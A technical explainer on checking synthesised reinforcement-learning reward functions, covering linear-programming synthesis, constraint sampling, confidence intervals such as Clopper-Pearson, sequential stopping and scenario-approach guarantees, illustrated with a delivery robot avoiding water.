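# Checking synthesised reward functions by simulation, statistical model checking and falsification

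## What does it mean for a reward function to meet the constraints of its task?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function assigns a number to each step of the agent's behaviour. Designers often write this function by hand and tweak it until the behaviour looks right. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes the difficulty of doing so as a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning. To synthesise a reward function instead, the designer states which behaviour is acceptable, and an algorithm computes a reward under which acceptable behaviour earns more than the rest. The algorithm usually relies on linear programming, a standard method for finding the best values of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Each requirement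 that one behaviour earn more than another is a constraint. A computer can go through every constraint in a small environment, but a large one has too many, so designers sample constraints by simulation, test the behaviour of agents trained on the reward, or search deliberately for behaviour that the reward wrongly prefers.

There is no established literature on checking synthesised rewards in these ways. The relevant ideas come from research on reward design, optimisation with randomly sampled constraints, statistical model checking (deciding from random simulations, with a stated chance of error, whether a system meets a formal property) and falsification (the directed search for a counterexample). Many of the results concern policies, learned reward models or test suites, so applying them to a synthesised reward requires justification.

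### Policies, values and features

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a start state, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The environment is everything in this process except the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same state. The value of a policy is the expected total discounted reward it collects from the start state.

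With thousands of states, nobody wants to set a separate reward for each. Abbeel and Ng instead describe a state by a short list of features φ, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane, and make the reward a weighted sum of them, w · φ. Expectations are linear, so the value of a policy π is a weighted sum too:

value of π = w · μ(π)

Here μ(π) stands for the feature expectations of π, the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows π. The environment and the policy affect the formula only through μ(π), which a designer can estimate by averaging simulated runs without knowing the weights. A requirement that policy π₁ beat policy π₂ becomes w · (μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)) > 0, a linear inequality in w that a linear program can take as a constraint. The same simulations can be reused for every candidate reward built on those features.

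### Three ways to state a task

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and locate their meaning in the preferences over policies that they induce. On that view a designer needs some way of writing down the preferences before asking whether a reward matches them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proposed three:

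- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set must have a higher start-state value than every policy outside it. In the strict version, all the acceptable policies must also tie for the best value; in the looser "range" version they may differ, so long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- An ordering of policies. The designer can rank some policies as great, some as good and some as bad, and stay indifferent about the others.
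- An ordering of trajectories, that is, of sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This suits tasks such as reaching a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

A reward function is said to realise a task when the values or returns it produces satisfy every constraint the task imposes. It fails if even one acceptable policy earns less than an unacceptable one.

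Some tasks have no such reward. The smallest example Abel and colleagues give has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Suppose the next state does not depend on the action. Then the value of a policy is the sum of a term for its choice in the first state (x₁ or x₂) and a term for its choice in the second (y₁ or y₂). The acceptable policies are worth x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂ whatever the rewards, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than both unacceptable ones.

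*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives the general condition behind this. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's expected discounted visits to each state-action pair. A single reward function can give all the acceptable policies an expected return above some threshold, and all the others a return below it, exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups of points (the smallest convex sets containing them) do not meet. In the two-state example, the midpoints of the two groups coincide, so the hulls meet.

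Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of some very small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous and less alike. The researchers warn that these trends may be particular to their environments. Abel and Ho's informal restatement, that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies, goes further than the 2021 theorem. It is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set.

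### From the task to a reward

When a suitable reward exists, a linear program can find it. A world with |S| states and |A| actions has |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies, so comparing each policy in a set of acceptable ones with every unacceptable policy can be impractical. Abel and colleagues instead use only the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in a single state, which they call the fringe.

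1. List the fringe.
2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, compute the expected discounted number of visits to each state and action. The value of the policy is then the sum of these visits, each multiplied by its still unknown reward.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value (in the strict version of the task).
4. Require each fringe policy to fall short of that value by at least ε, the margin.
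5. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise report that no such reward exists.

The margin is needed because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies tie, so it would otherwise pass any test phrased as "at least as good". The program also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, which the published pseudocode omits. Without this limit, if some reward achieves a margin of 1, ten times that reward achieves a margin of 10, and so on, so the margin has no maximum.

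The constraints can leave out nearly all the unacceptable policies because, by the policy-improvement theorem, any policy that is not optimal can reach an optimal one through a series of single-state changes, each of them an improvement. Suppose the fringe constraints hold, so that every fringe policy is worth less than every acceptable one. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, an improving path to it from an acceptable policy would have to leave the acceptable set, and the first policy outside the set would belong to the fringe. That policy would be worth less than the acceptable one before it, so the path could not be improving. The optimal policy is therefore acceptable. It follows that an improving path from any unacceptable policy to the optimal one must enter the acceptable set through a fringe policy. The starting policy is worth no more than that fringe policy, and so less than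 every acceptable policy.

The answer "no such reward exists" can be trusted because the fringe constraints are a subset of the task's constraints, so if no reward can satisfy the subset, none can satisfy the whole. One cause of this answer to watch for is a designer labelling one policy acceptable and another unacceptable when they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same behaviour and have the same value under every reward, so no reward can separate them.

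Abel and colleagues extend the method to a finite collection of environments that share states and actions. They pool the constraints, and the program either finds one reward for all the environments or shows that none exists. There may be none even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In their example, the agent must choose the first action in the first state and the second action in the second state. In one environment, the first action keeps the agent in its current state and the second moves it to the other state. In the other environment, these effects are swapped. A reward that depends only on the state would have to favour the first state in one environment and the second state in the other, so no such reward works for both.

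Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, wrote a version of the program in which the unknowns are feature weights. They start from a single target policy. For every state s and feature i they compute D(s, i), the expected discounted total of feature i when the agent starts in s and follows the target policy, and Dₐ(s, i), the same total when the agent first takes action a and follows the target policy after that. The program is then:

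maximise δ, subject to

Σᵢ D(s, i) wᵢ ≥ Σᵢ Dₐ(s, i) wᵢ + δ for every state s and every action a other than the target's,

−1 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 for every feature i.

The margin δ is the smallest amount by which the target action beats any alternative in any state, and the limits on the weights keep it bounded. Sowerby and colleagues repeat the inequalities with a smaller discount factor because rewards that still work with a short horizon tend to be ones an agent can learn from quickly. Their constraints also differ slightly from those of the fringe. A fringe policy deviates every time it visits the state in question, and Abel and colleagues measure the effect from the start state. Sowerby and colleagues let the agent deviate once and measure the effect from the state where it deviates, so their constraints also cover states the agent would never reach from the start.

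On a standard small grid with a goal and a lava cell, their program returned a step penalty of 0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and a lava penalty of 1. The usual hand-written values are 0.04, 1 and 1.

### Why the constraints have to be sampled

An environment with a million states, four actions and a single acceptable policy has three million fringe policies, because the policy could have taken three other actions in each state. (The 2021 proof bounds the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies. This omits the number of states, but the algorithm still runs in polynomial time with that factor included.) Three million is far fewer than the 4 to the power 1,000,000 deterministic policies in this environment. If the designer has all the transition probabilities in a table and uses only a few features, a modern solver can handle three million short inequalities.

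A designer of a large environment seldom has such a table. More often, the designer has a simulator and must estimate each policy's feature expectations from simulated runs. If simulating one fringe policy accurately enough takes a second, simulating three million takes 35 days. An environment with a million states is still small, since six quantities with ten possible values each produce that many. Twelve such quantities produce a trillion states and three trillion fringe policies. The number of fringe policies rises further if the task accepts many policies.

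A list is impossible when states and actions are continuous. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on recovering a reward from observed behaviour, Ng and Russell used linear combinations of features for state spaces that may be infinite. This reduces the number of unknowns but not the number of constraints. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) reduce both. They restrict the unknown functions to a finite number of parameters and replace the uncountably many constraints with a random finite subset, and they bound how many draws are enough for a given accuracy.

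A related result in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) shows how hard the complete job can be. It concerns an algorithm that has to learn every reward compatible with an expert's behaviour. Even when the algorithm may query a simulator freely and the expert is deterministic, the number of samples it needs grows with the number of states. The problem is easier if the expert's policy is known in advance, as it is when a designer writes down the acceptable policy. The number of comparisons is still very large, and the practical response is to make only some of them.

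### A delivery robot

A small example shows what a sample can miss. A robot on a 10 by 10 grid has to deliver a parcel, and it must avoid water if a dry route exists. It moves one cell at a time in any of eight directions. (With only four directions, the lengths of two routes between the same cells would always differ by an even number of steps, which would exclude one of the cases below.) The episode ends at delivery, and rewards are not discounted. The reward has three features: 10 for the delivery, minus 1 for each step, and minus p for each wet cell the robot enters.

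Suppose the shortest route over one wet cell takes n steps and the shortest dry route takes d more. The wet route earns 10 − n − p and the dry route earns 10 − n − d, so the reward is wrongly higher for the wet route exactly when d exceeds p. At d = p the routes tie, which is not counted as a violation in this example.

Suppose synthesis returned p = 6. The robot starts in a corner, and the goal is eight columns away in the same row. A wet strip one cell wide lies halfway between them and covers the first six rows. Driving straight through takes 8 steps and earns 10 − 8 − 6 = −4. Driving around the end of the strip takes 12 steps and earns 10 − 12 = −2. Here d = 4, and the reward ranks the routes correctly, with a margin of 2.

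If the strip is extended to nine of the ten rows and the goal is moved down by one row, the direct route still takes 8 steps and earns −4. The way round now takes 17 steps and earns −7. With d = 9, the route through the puddle earns 3 points more, so a robot that plans perfectly will drive through it.

Each layout of wet and dry cells is a separate environment, and the designer wants one set of weights for all of them, so the task contributes a constraint for every layout that offers both kinds of route. With 100 cells, each wet or dry, there are 2 to the power 100 layouts, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to list. A designer who knew the rule d > p could remove the fault by setting p to 100, more than any detour on a grid of 100 cells. The example keeps p at 6 so that there is a fault to find, and it assumes that d exceeds 6 in 1 layout in 1,000. In realistic tasks with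 many features, designers have no such simple rule.

### Violation rate and failure rate

The figure "one layout in 1,000" depends on the distribution from which layouts are sampled, which the designer has to choose. The violation rate is then the probability that a task constraint drawn from this sampling distribution fails under the candidate reward. For the robot, it is 0.001. The rate depends only on the reward, the task and the sampling distribution, so it is defined even if no agent exists.

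The failure rate is the probability that one run of a given policy breaks the task's requirement, here by entering a wet cell when a dry route was available. If the robot plans perfectly, it enters the water in exactly those layouts where the wet route earns more reward. The failure rate is then also 0.001, provided the layouts come from the same distribution, restricted to those that offer both kinds of route.

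The two rates can easily differ. Suppose training was imperfect, and the robot also blunders into a puddle in 2 per cent of the layouts that the reward ranks correctly. The failure rate rises to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02, or about 2.1 per cent, while the violation rate stays at 0.1 per cent. Nearly all the failures found by testing the robot's behaviour would then come from training. Imperfect training can also hide a fault in the reward. A robot that met only short detours in training may have learned never to touch water. Its failure rate is zero, but the fault would appear if someone trained a more capable planner on the same reward. The failure rate also depends on where the robot is used. If it moves to a building where one layout in ten has a long detour, a perfect planner fails in a tenth of its runs, even though the reward is the same.

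Even if the target policy is optimal under a reward function, an agent stopped after a fixed amount of training could still be doing the wrong thing under some such functions. Sowerby and colleagues generated about 10 million random reward functions for the lava grid and kept the 5,000 under which the target policy was optimal from every state, so none of the 5,000 violates a constraint when judged against that policy. They then trained agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, and counted over 10,000 steps how often the agent's preferred action matched the target policy. The counts differed widely between reward functions.

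## How is the violation rate estimated from simulations, and how certain is the estimate?

A designer estimates a violation rate much as a factory inspector estimates the share of defective parts, by checking a random sample:

1. Fix the candidate reward.
2. Choose a sampling distribution and a number of draws, n.
3. Draw n constraints from the distribution, independently of each other and of the constraints that went into synthesis.
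4. Check each constraint under the reward.
5. Count the violations, k, and report k/n with an interval around it.

The constraints have to be fresh because the linear program set the weights to satisfy the constraints it received. Rechecking those would find no violations even if the reward failed everywhere else. The draws also have to be independent. Suppose the designer generates 30 layouts for the delivery robot and picks ten start-goal pairs in each. That makes 300 constraints, but if the ten in one layout tend to hold or fail together, the sample carries little more information than 30 independent draws.

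### Confidence and coverage

Another sample of n constraints would usually give a different k, so a confidence interval gives a range for the true rate. The method that computes this range from a sample should capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples. This share is the confidence level, usually 95 per cent. The method's coverage is the share of samples in which the range actually contains the true rate, and it can depend on both n and the true rate.

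In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a method sound if its coverage is at least the confidence level for every true probability. Good average coverage across all possible probabilities is not enough, because a designer has one reward with one violation rate, and the method's coverage may be poor at that rate. They study random runs of a system model, each of which either has some property or lacks it. The same mathematics applies to randomly drawn constraints that either hold or fail, so the paper's results on probabilities carry over to violation rates, provided the designer can determine with certainty whether each constraint holds.

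### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

Most introductory courses teach the Wald interval, which at 95 per cent confidence is

k/n ± 1.96 × √( (k/n)(1 − k/n) / n )

The normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal distribution. If the sample contains no violations, k/n is zero and the interval has zero width. The robot's reward has a violation rate of 0.001, so 74 per cent of samples of 300 layouts contain no violation. For these samples the interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true rate, so its coverage, the share of samples whose interval contains the true rate, is about 26 per cent.

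A larger sample does not always improve the interval's coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage for a true rate of 0.005. It climbs slowly to 0.945 at 591 draws, then drops to 0.792 at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one violation, which have a probability of 15 per cent. The upper end of their interval lies just above 0.005 at 591 draws but just below it at 592, so the interval no longer contains the true rate.

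*Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) describes the Wald interval as already obsolete in 1927, but it is still used. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using it in tests of language models, where a model can easily answer every question in a small test correctly. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time, averaged over true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1.

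### The Okamoto bound and the Clopper-Pearson interval

The simplest sound method is the Okamoto bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality for sums of bounded random quantities. Whatever the true violation rate v, the probability that k/n exceeds v by h or more is at most e^(−2nh²), and the same limit applies to falling short by h. If the designer accepts a total error probability α, the number of draws must satisfy

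n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2h²)

For an error of h = 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence (α = 0.05), the method needs ln(2/α)/(2h²) = 3.689/0.0002 draws, which rounds up to 18,445. This number does not depend on v, which makes planning easy but wastes draws when v is near zero, because estimates vary much less there than when v is near a half.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. Its upper limit is the violation rate at which a sample would have probability α/2 of containing k or fewer violations. Its lower limit is the rate at which a sample would have probability α/2 of containing k or more. Software finds both from the beta distribution:

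lower limit = B(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = B(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

Here B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. The lower limit is 0 when k = 0, and the upper limit is 1 when k = n.

For the same error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, Budde and colleagues give a worst case of 9,701 draws, when half of the constraints fail. The advantage of Clopper-Pearson over Okamoto is far larger when the violation rate is near zero. Suppose the designer makes 18,445 draws for the robot and finds 18 violations, about as many as a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce. The Okamoto interval for the violation rate is 0 to 1.1 per cent, while the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.06 to 0.15 per cent.

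Budde and colleagues also computed coverage for 50 draws at 90 per cent confidence. The Wald interval's coverage falls below 90 per cent for many true rates. The Okamoto bound's coverage stays above 98 per cent, so its intervals are wider than they need to be. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval. Of the statistical model checking tools they surveyed, eight estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs. Five of those eight used a sound method by default, and three of the five used the Okamoto bound.

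Some statisticians prefer other intervals to Clopper-Pearson. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 draws and the Agresti-Coull interval for more. Bowyer and colleagues favour Wilson over Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) explains that no interval can have exactly the intended coverage, because counts are whole numbers. A method's coverage must therefore fall below 95 per cent for some rates or stay above it for most. Brown and colleagues want coverage close to 95 per cent and accept that it sometimes falls below, whereas Budde and colleagues do not accept this. In the simulations of *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Wilson coverage fell as low as 89 per cent, while Clopper-Pearson coverage was almost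 always above 95 per cent, with modestly wider intervals.

Coverage can dip further when violations are rare. With 300 draws and a true rate of 0.00058, Wilson coverage is 84 per cent, because a single violation pushes the lower limit above the true rate. This error overstates the violation rate, so a designer who only wants an upper limit can accept it. But Clopper-Pearson has no such dips and takes little more effort, so it is the better default for checking a reward.

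### When no constraint fails

With a good reward, the sample will often contain no violations. The designer then mainly wants to know how high the violation rate could still be, and can spend the whole error probability on the upper limit. If the true rate is v, the chance that all n constraints hold is (1 − v)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent limit is the rate at which this chance is 0.05:

(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − v) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

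For small v, ln(1 − v) is close to −v, so v ≈ 3/n. With 300 draws and no violations, this approximation gives a limit of 1 per cent, and the exact calculation gives 0.99 per cent. The one-sided Okamoto bound for the same sample is 7.1 per cent. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 draws without a violation, and a limit of 0.01 per cent requires about 30,000. If the 300 constraints came from 30 layouts, and all the constraints in a layout always held or failed together, the limit would be 9.5 per cent.

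The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A second paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as evidence that a technique is safe.

The upper limit is a poor estimate of the violation rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits as a precaution can backfire when later decisions depend on them. Suppose one reward has no violations in 300 draws and another has ten in 3,000. The upper limits are 1 per cent and just under 0.6 per cent, so a designer who picks the reward with the lower limit picks the one with ten known violations. Its limit is lower because its sample was ten times larger. Winkler and colleagues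 would combine the sample with a prior probability distribution over the rate, based on what the designer already knows.

The limit also assumes that the designer fixed the reward before looking at the sample. If the designer tests 20 candidates on the same 300 constraints and reports the best one, its result may be due to luck. A simple correction uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several errors is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allowing each candidate an error probability of 0.05/20 keeps the total at 0.05 and raises the limit for a candidate without violations from 1 to 2 per cent.

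### When the returns are estimates too

So far the robot has moved exactly as commanded, so the designer could check a layout by counting steps and wet cells. If its wheels sometimes slip, each constraint compares the expected returns of two policies, one that takes the dry route and one that takes the wet route. The designer has to estimate both returns from rollouts for each layout in the sample.

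Let D be the return of one rollout of the acceptable policy minus the return of one rollout of the unacceptable policy. The constraint holds if the mean of D is at least zero. To check this, the designer runs m pairs of rollouts and computes a confidence interval for the mean. The verdict is "holds" if the whole interval is at or above zero, "fails" if the whole interval is below zero, and "undecided" otherwise. Budde and colleagues turn confidence intervals into tests in the same way, with the answers yes, no and unknown.

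Noise in the returns is what leaves constraints undecided, and paired random seeds can remove much of it. The variance of D is

Var(D) = Var(G₁) + Var(G₂) − 2 Cov(G₁, G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two rollouts. With independent rollouts the covariance is zero. If both rollouts use the same seed, the floor is equally slippery in both, and a run that is slow on one route tends to be slow on the other. Suppose each return has a standard deviation of 3. Independent rollouts give D a variance of 18. With a correlation of 0.9 between the returns, the variance is 1.8, and the designer needs a tenth as many pairs for the same precision.

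Bowyer and colleagues give the corresponding formulas for language models that answer either the same questions or different ones. The saving depends on both rollouts using the same random number for the same event. If one route uses an extra random number, all the later numbers shift by one place and most of the correlation disappears. The designer can avoid this by tying each random number to a cell and a time step. Different layouts still need different seeds to keep the draws independent.

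The normal approximation can fail as badly for this interval as it does for proportions. Budde and colleagues tried it on a small model in which a large reward turns up about once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true mean only about 39 per cent of the time, because most sets of 500 runs did not include the large reward. A sound interval requires limits a and b such that every possible value of D lies between them.

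Given such limits, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality when the number of runs is fixed. Let F(x) be the probability that D is at most x. The inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − β, the sampled fraction of values at or below x differs from F(x) by no more than

η = √( ln(2/β) / (2m) )

for every x at once. To get a lower limit for the mean, the designer replaces the largest fraction η of the sampled values with a and takes the average. For the upper limit, the designer replaces the smallest fraction η with b.

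Suppose D must lie between −10 and 10, and that 1,000 pairs of rollouts gave values between 1 and 3 with an average of 2. With β = 0.05, η is 0.043. Moving 4.3 per cent of the values down to −10 lowers the average by at most 0.56, since none exceeds 3. Moving 4.3 per cent up to 10 raises it by at most 0.39, since none is below 1. The mean therefore lies between 1.44 and 2.39, and the constraint holds. Hoeffding's inequality would give 2 ± 0.86. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be as narrow as half its width. Budde and colleagues found that Hoeffding's intervals were 1.72 times as wide on average across 44 benchmark problems.

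The number of rollouts needed depends heavily on a and b. If rollouts end after 40 steps and the designer cannot narrow the range further, a return could be as low as −280 (40 steps, all into wet cells) or as high as 9 (delivery on the first step). D could then be anywhere from −289 to 289. By Hoeffding's inequality, an interval of ± 2 would take about 154,000 pairs of rollouts, compared with 185 when D lies between −10 and 10. Without a limit on the number of steps, an undiscounted return has no lower limit, and the samples alone cannot support either "holds" or "fails", since each verdict needs a lower limit on one policy's expected return. Discounting avoids this problem because, if every step's reward lies between −r and r, the return lies between −r/(1 − γ) and r/(1 − γ).

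Undecided constraints have to be counted as violations. If each inner interval has an error probability of at most β, a constraint that really fails gets the verdict "holds" with probability at most β. The probability q that a draw produces any other verdict is therefore at least v(1 − β), so v is at most q/(1 − β). The designer counts every verdict other than "holds", computes the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for q, and divides it by 1 − β to get an upper limit for v.

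For example, 300 draws might give 294 constraints that hold, six undecided and none that fail. If the six undecided constraints are counted as violations, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the violation rate is 3.9 per cent, and dividing by 0.95 gives 4.1 per cent. Leaving them out would wrongly lower the limit to about 1 per cent, because constraints stay undecided when the two returns are close, and violations are hardest to exclude in those cases.

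A designer who needs to trust every verdict, perhaps to repair each violation found, can divide the error probability among the layouts instead. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes this use of the union bound for models with many unknown transition probabilities. If 300 layouts share 0.01 of the error probability, leaving 0.04 for the violation rate, ln(2/β) rises from 3.7 to 11, so each layout needs about three times as many rollouts.

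### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

Both calculations assume that the designer chose the number of draws in advance. If the designer instead keeps sampling until the result is good enough, a wrong report becomes more likely, because each check gives a bad reward another chance to pass. Suppose a designer wants to report a violation rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. By Clopper-Pearson this takes 299 draws with no violations, 473 with one, or 628 with two. The designer checks at 299 draws and, if the sample does not qualify, continues to 473 and then to 628. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, the probability of a wrong report is 5 per cent at the first check, rising to 7.6 per cent by the second and 9.3 per cent by the third.

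Waiting for a narrow interval causes the same problem, but less visibly. The Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when the sample happens to contain few violations, so the designer tends to stop after such a sample and continue after one with more violations. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) proved that, for intervals of the usual kind at a high enough confidence level, there is a value of the true probability that the interval is certain to exclude at some point if sampling never ends. This happens because the sample average keeps fluctuating and occasionally moves further from the true value than the interval allows.

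Budde and colleagues tested a common procedure that recomputes a normal interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough. On 44 benchmark problems on estimating expected rewards, its coverage fell as low as 72 per cent instead of the intended 95. Only two of ten tools that estimate probabilities to a requested precision used a sound method by default.

The simplest remedy is to compute the number of draws beforehand from the worst case, which gives the figure of 9,701. A designer can also allot part of the error probability to a small first sample, which gives a rough range for the rate, and compute the size of the second sample from that range. A third option is to plan several checks and divide the error probability among them. With three checks at 0.05/3 each, the designer in the example would need 408 draws without a violation at the first check instead of 299.

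How the error probability is divided among the checks matters if the number of checks is unlimited. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the checks are equally spaced and the error probability is halved at each one, the width of the intervals never shrinks to zero, because lowering the error probability widens the interval as much as the new draws narrow it. It works better to reduce the error probability more slowly and to space the checks further and further apart, for instance at 100, 200, 400 and 800 draws.

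They recommend confidence sequences, which give an interval at every sample size, such that all the intervals contain the true value with the stated probability. The designer can therefore check the interval after every draw and stop at any time. Sequential hypothesis tests, which suit yes-or-no questions about an agent's behaviour, also allow early stopping. Kueffner and colleagues estimated the probabilities of moves between states, and their tool needed on average a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best, partly because it also chose better places to sample. The guarantee also holds for violation rates, because both problems involve repeated draws with two outcomes, though the reduction in samples may not carry over. For slipping robots, a confidence sequence for bounded returns would let the designer add rollouts on an undecided layout until the interval no longer contains zero.

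## What do the constraints sampled during synthesis already guarantee?

The constraints used in synthesis are evidence about the ones the designer left out, although they cannot serve as a test. If the designer drew the synthesis constraints at random and the program satisfied them all, most other constraints from the same distribution probably hold too. How many hold depends on the sample size and on how many unknowns the program could adjust.

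### Why a few constraints fix the reward

The delivery robot is the simplest case if the penalty for a wet cell is the only unknown. The designer draws N layouts and chooses the smallest penalty that ranks the routes correctly in all of them. This penalty equals the longest detour in the sample, so the designer could delete every layout but the one with that detour without changing the reward. The reward ranks the routes wrongly in a further random layout only if that layout has a longer detour. Each of the N + 1 layouts is equally likely to have the longest detour, so this happens with probability at most 1/(N + 1). The procedure can easily produce a penalty of 6. If 1 layout in 1,000 has a detour longer than 6, 37 per cent of samples of 1,000 layouts contain no such layout.

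With more unknowns, more constraints can determine the solution. In two dimensions, the best point is usually a corner where two constraint lines cross, and no other line touches it. A support constraint is one whose removal would let the program reach a better solution. A convex program with d unknowns never has more than d support constraints, however large the sample. The solution can violate a new constraint only if that constraint would become a support constraint when added to the program, so the expected violation rate is at most d/(N + 1).

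### How many constraints are enough

A low expected rate does not rule out an unlucky sample. A guarantee therefore needs two numbers: the violation rate ε that the designer will accept, and the probability β that the reward exceeds it anyway. (Here ε is no longer a margin, and d is the number of unknowns, not the length of a detour.)

De Farias and Van Roy proved an early result of this kind for linear constraints in 2004. They approximated a value function, which gives the expected discounted total cost from each state, by a weighted sum of features. The linear program for the weights has one constraint for every pair of state and action, and they kept only a random subset. Written in terms of ε, their sample size is

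N ≥ (4/ε) × (d ln(12/ε) + ln(2/β))

The number of states does not appear in this result. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek (2014), in *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems*, restate it for value functions and point out two weaknesses. First, the required sampling distribution depends on the optimal policy, which the linear program is supposed to find. This is less of a problem for a designer who has already written down an acceptable policy. Second, the usual limit on the loss from following the resulting policy no longer applies, because it assumes that every constraint holds. Synthesised rewards have the same problem, because the proof that a reward's optimal policy is acceptable uses every fringe constraint and breaks down if even one constraint outside the sample fails.

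Campi and Garatti found a sharper bound in 2008. Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, states it for convex programs with randomly drawn constraints, a method known as the scenario approach:

probability that the violation rate exceeds ε ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i constraints out of N. The sum is the probability of fewer than d violations in N draws when each draw fails with probability ε. Setting it equal to β and solving for ε gives the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for a sample with d − 1 violations. A reward with 20 unknowns that satisfies all its fitting constraints therefore gets the same limit as a finished reward that violates 19 constraints in a fresh sample of the same size. The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because it is exact for programs that always have d support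 constraints.

Suppose a program has 20 unknowns, say 19 feature weights and the margin, and the designer wants a violation rate of at most 1 per cent with an error probability of one in a million. A simple condition that is enough to satisfy the bound is

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

This gives 200 × (13.8 + 20), or 6,764 constraints. Solving the sum numerically lowers the figure to 4,868. The 2004 formula gives about 62,500, but its guarantee holds for every weight vector that satisfies the sampled constraints, whereas Campi and Garatti's holds only for the optimal one.

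When the margin is one of the unknowns, the guarantee limits how often constraints fall short of the fitted margin. If that margin is positive, the reward function can still rank the two policies correctly in some of these cases, so the true violation rate can be well below the limit.

### Where the guarantee stops

The bound rests on five assumptions:

- The designer draws the constraints independently from the sampling distribution.
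- Each constraint permits a convex set of weights. Linear constraints always do.
- The program has a solution for every possible sample. A program that maximises the margin does, since zero weights with a zero margin satisfy everything.
- The solution is unique. If two features always change together, the program can shift weight from one to the other without any effect, and the designer needs a fixed rule for breaking the tie.
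- The coefficients in the constraints, which are differences in feature expectations, are exactly right.

The problem is no longer convex if the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum. In *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*, Geng, Xie and Modarresi (2019) explain that every sampled constraint may then be a support constraint, which leaves no guarantee. They also describe a newer theorem that doesn't need convexity but requires a small subset of the sample from which the same algorithm finds the same solution. If 20 of 6,764 constraints were enough to reproduce a reward, the bound on its violation rate would be 2.3 per cent at the same error probability. Finding the smallest such subset can take a great deal of computation.

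The last assumption fails whenever the designer estimates feature expectations from rollouts. If each constraint has its own independent rollouts, the bound still holds, but for the noisy constraints. It limits the probability that a new constraint, with newly simulated coefficients, falls short of the margin. A constraint that is truly violated can pass only if the simulation overestimates the difference in returns by at least the margin. If this happens with probability at most η for any such constraint, the true violation rate is at most ε/(1 − η).

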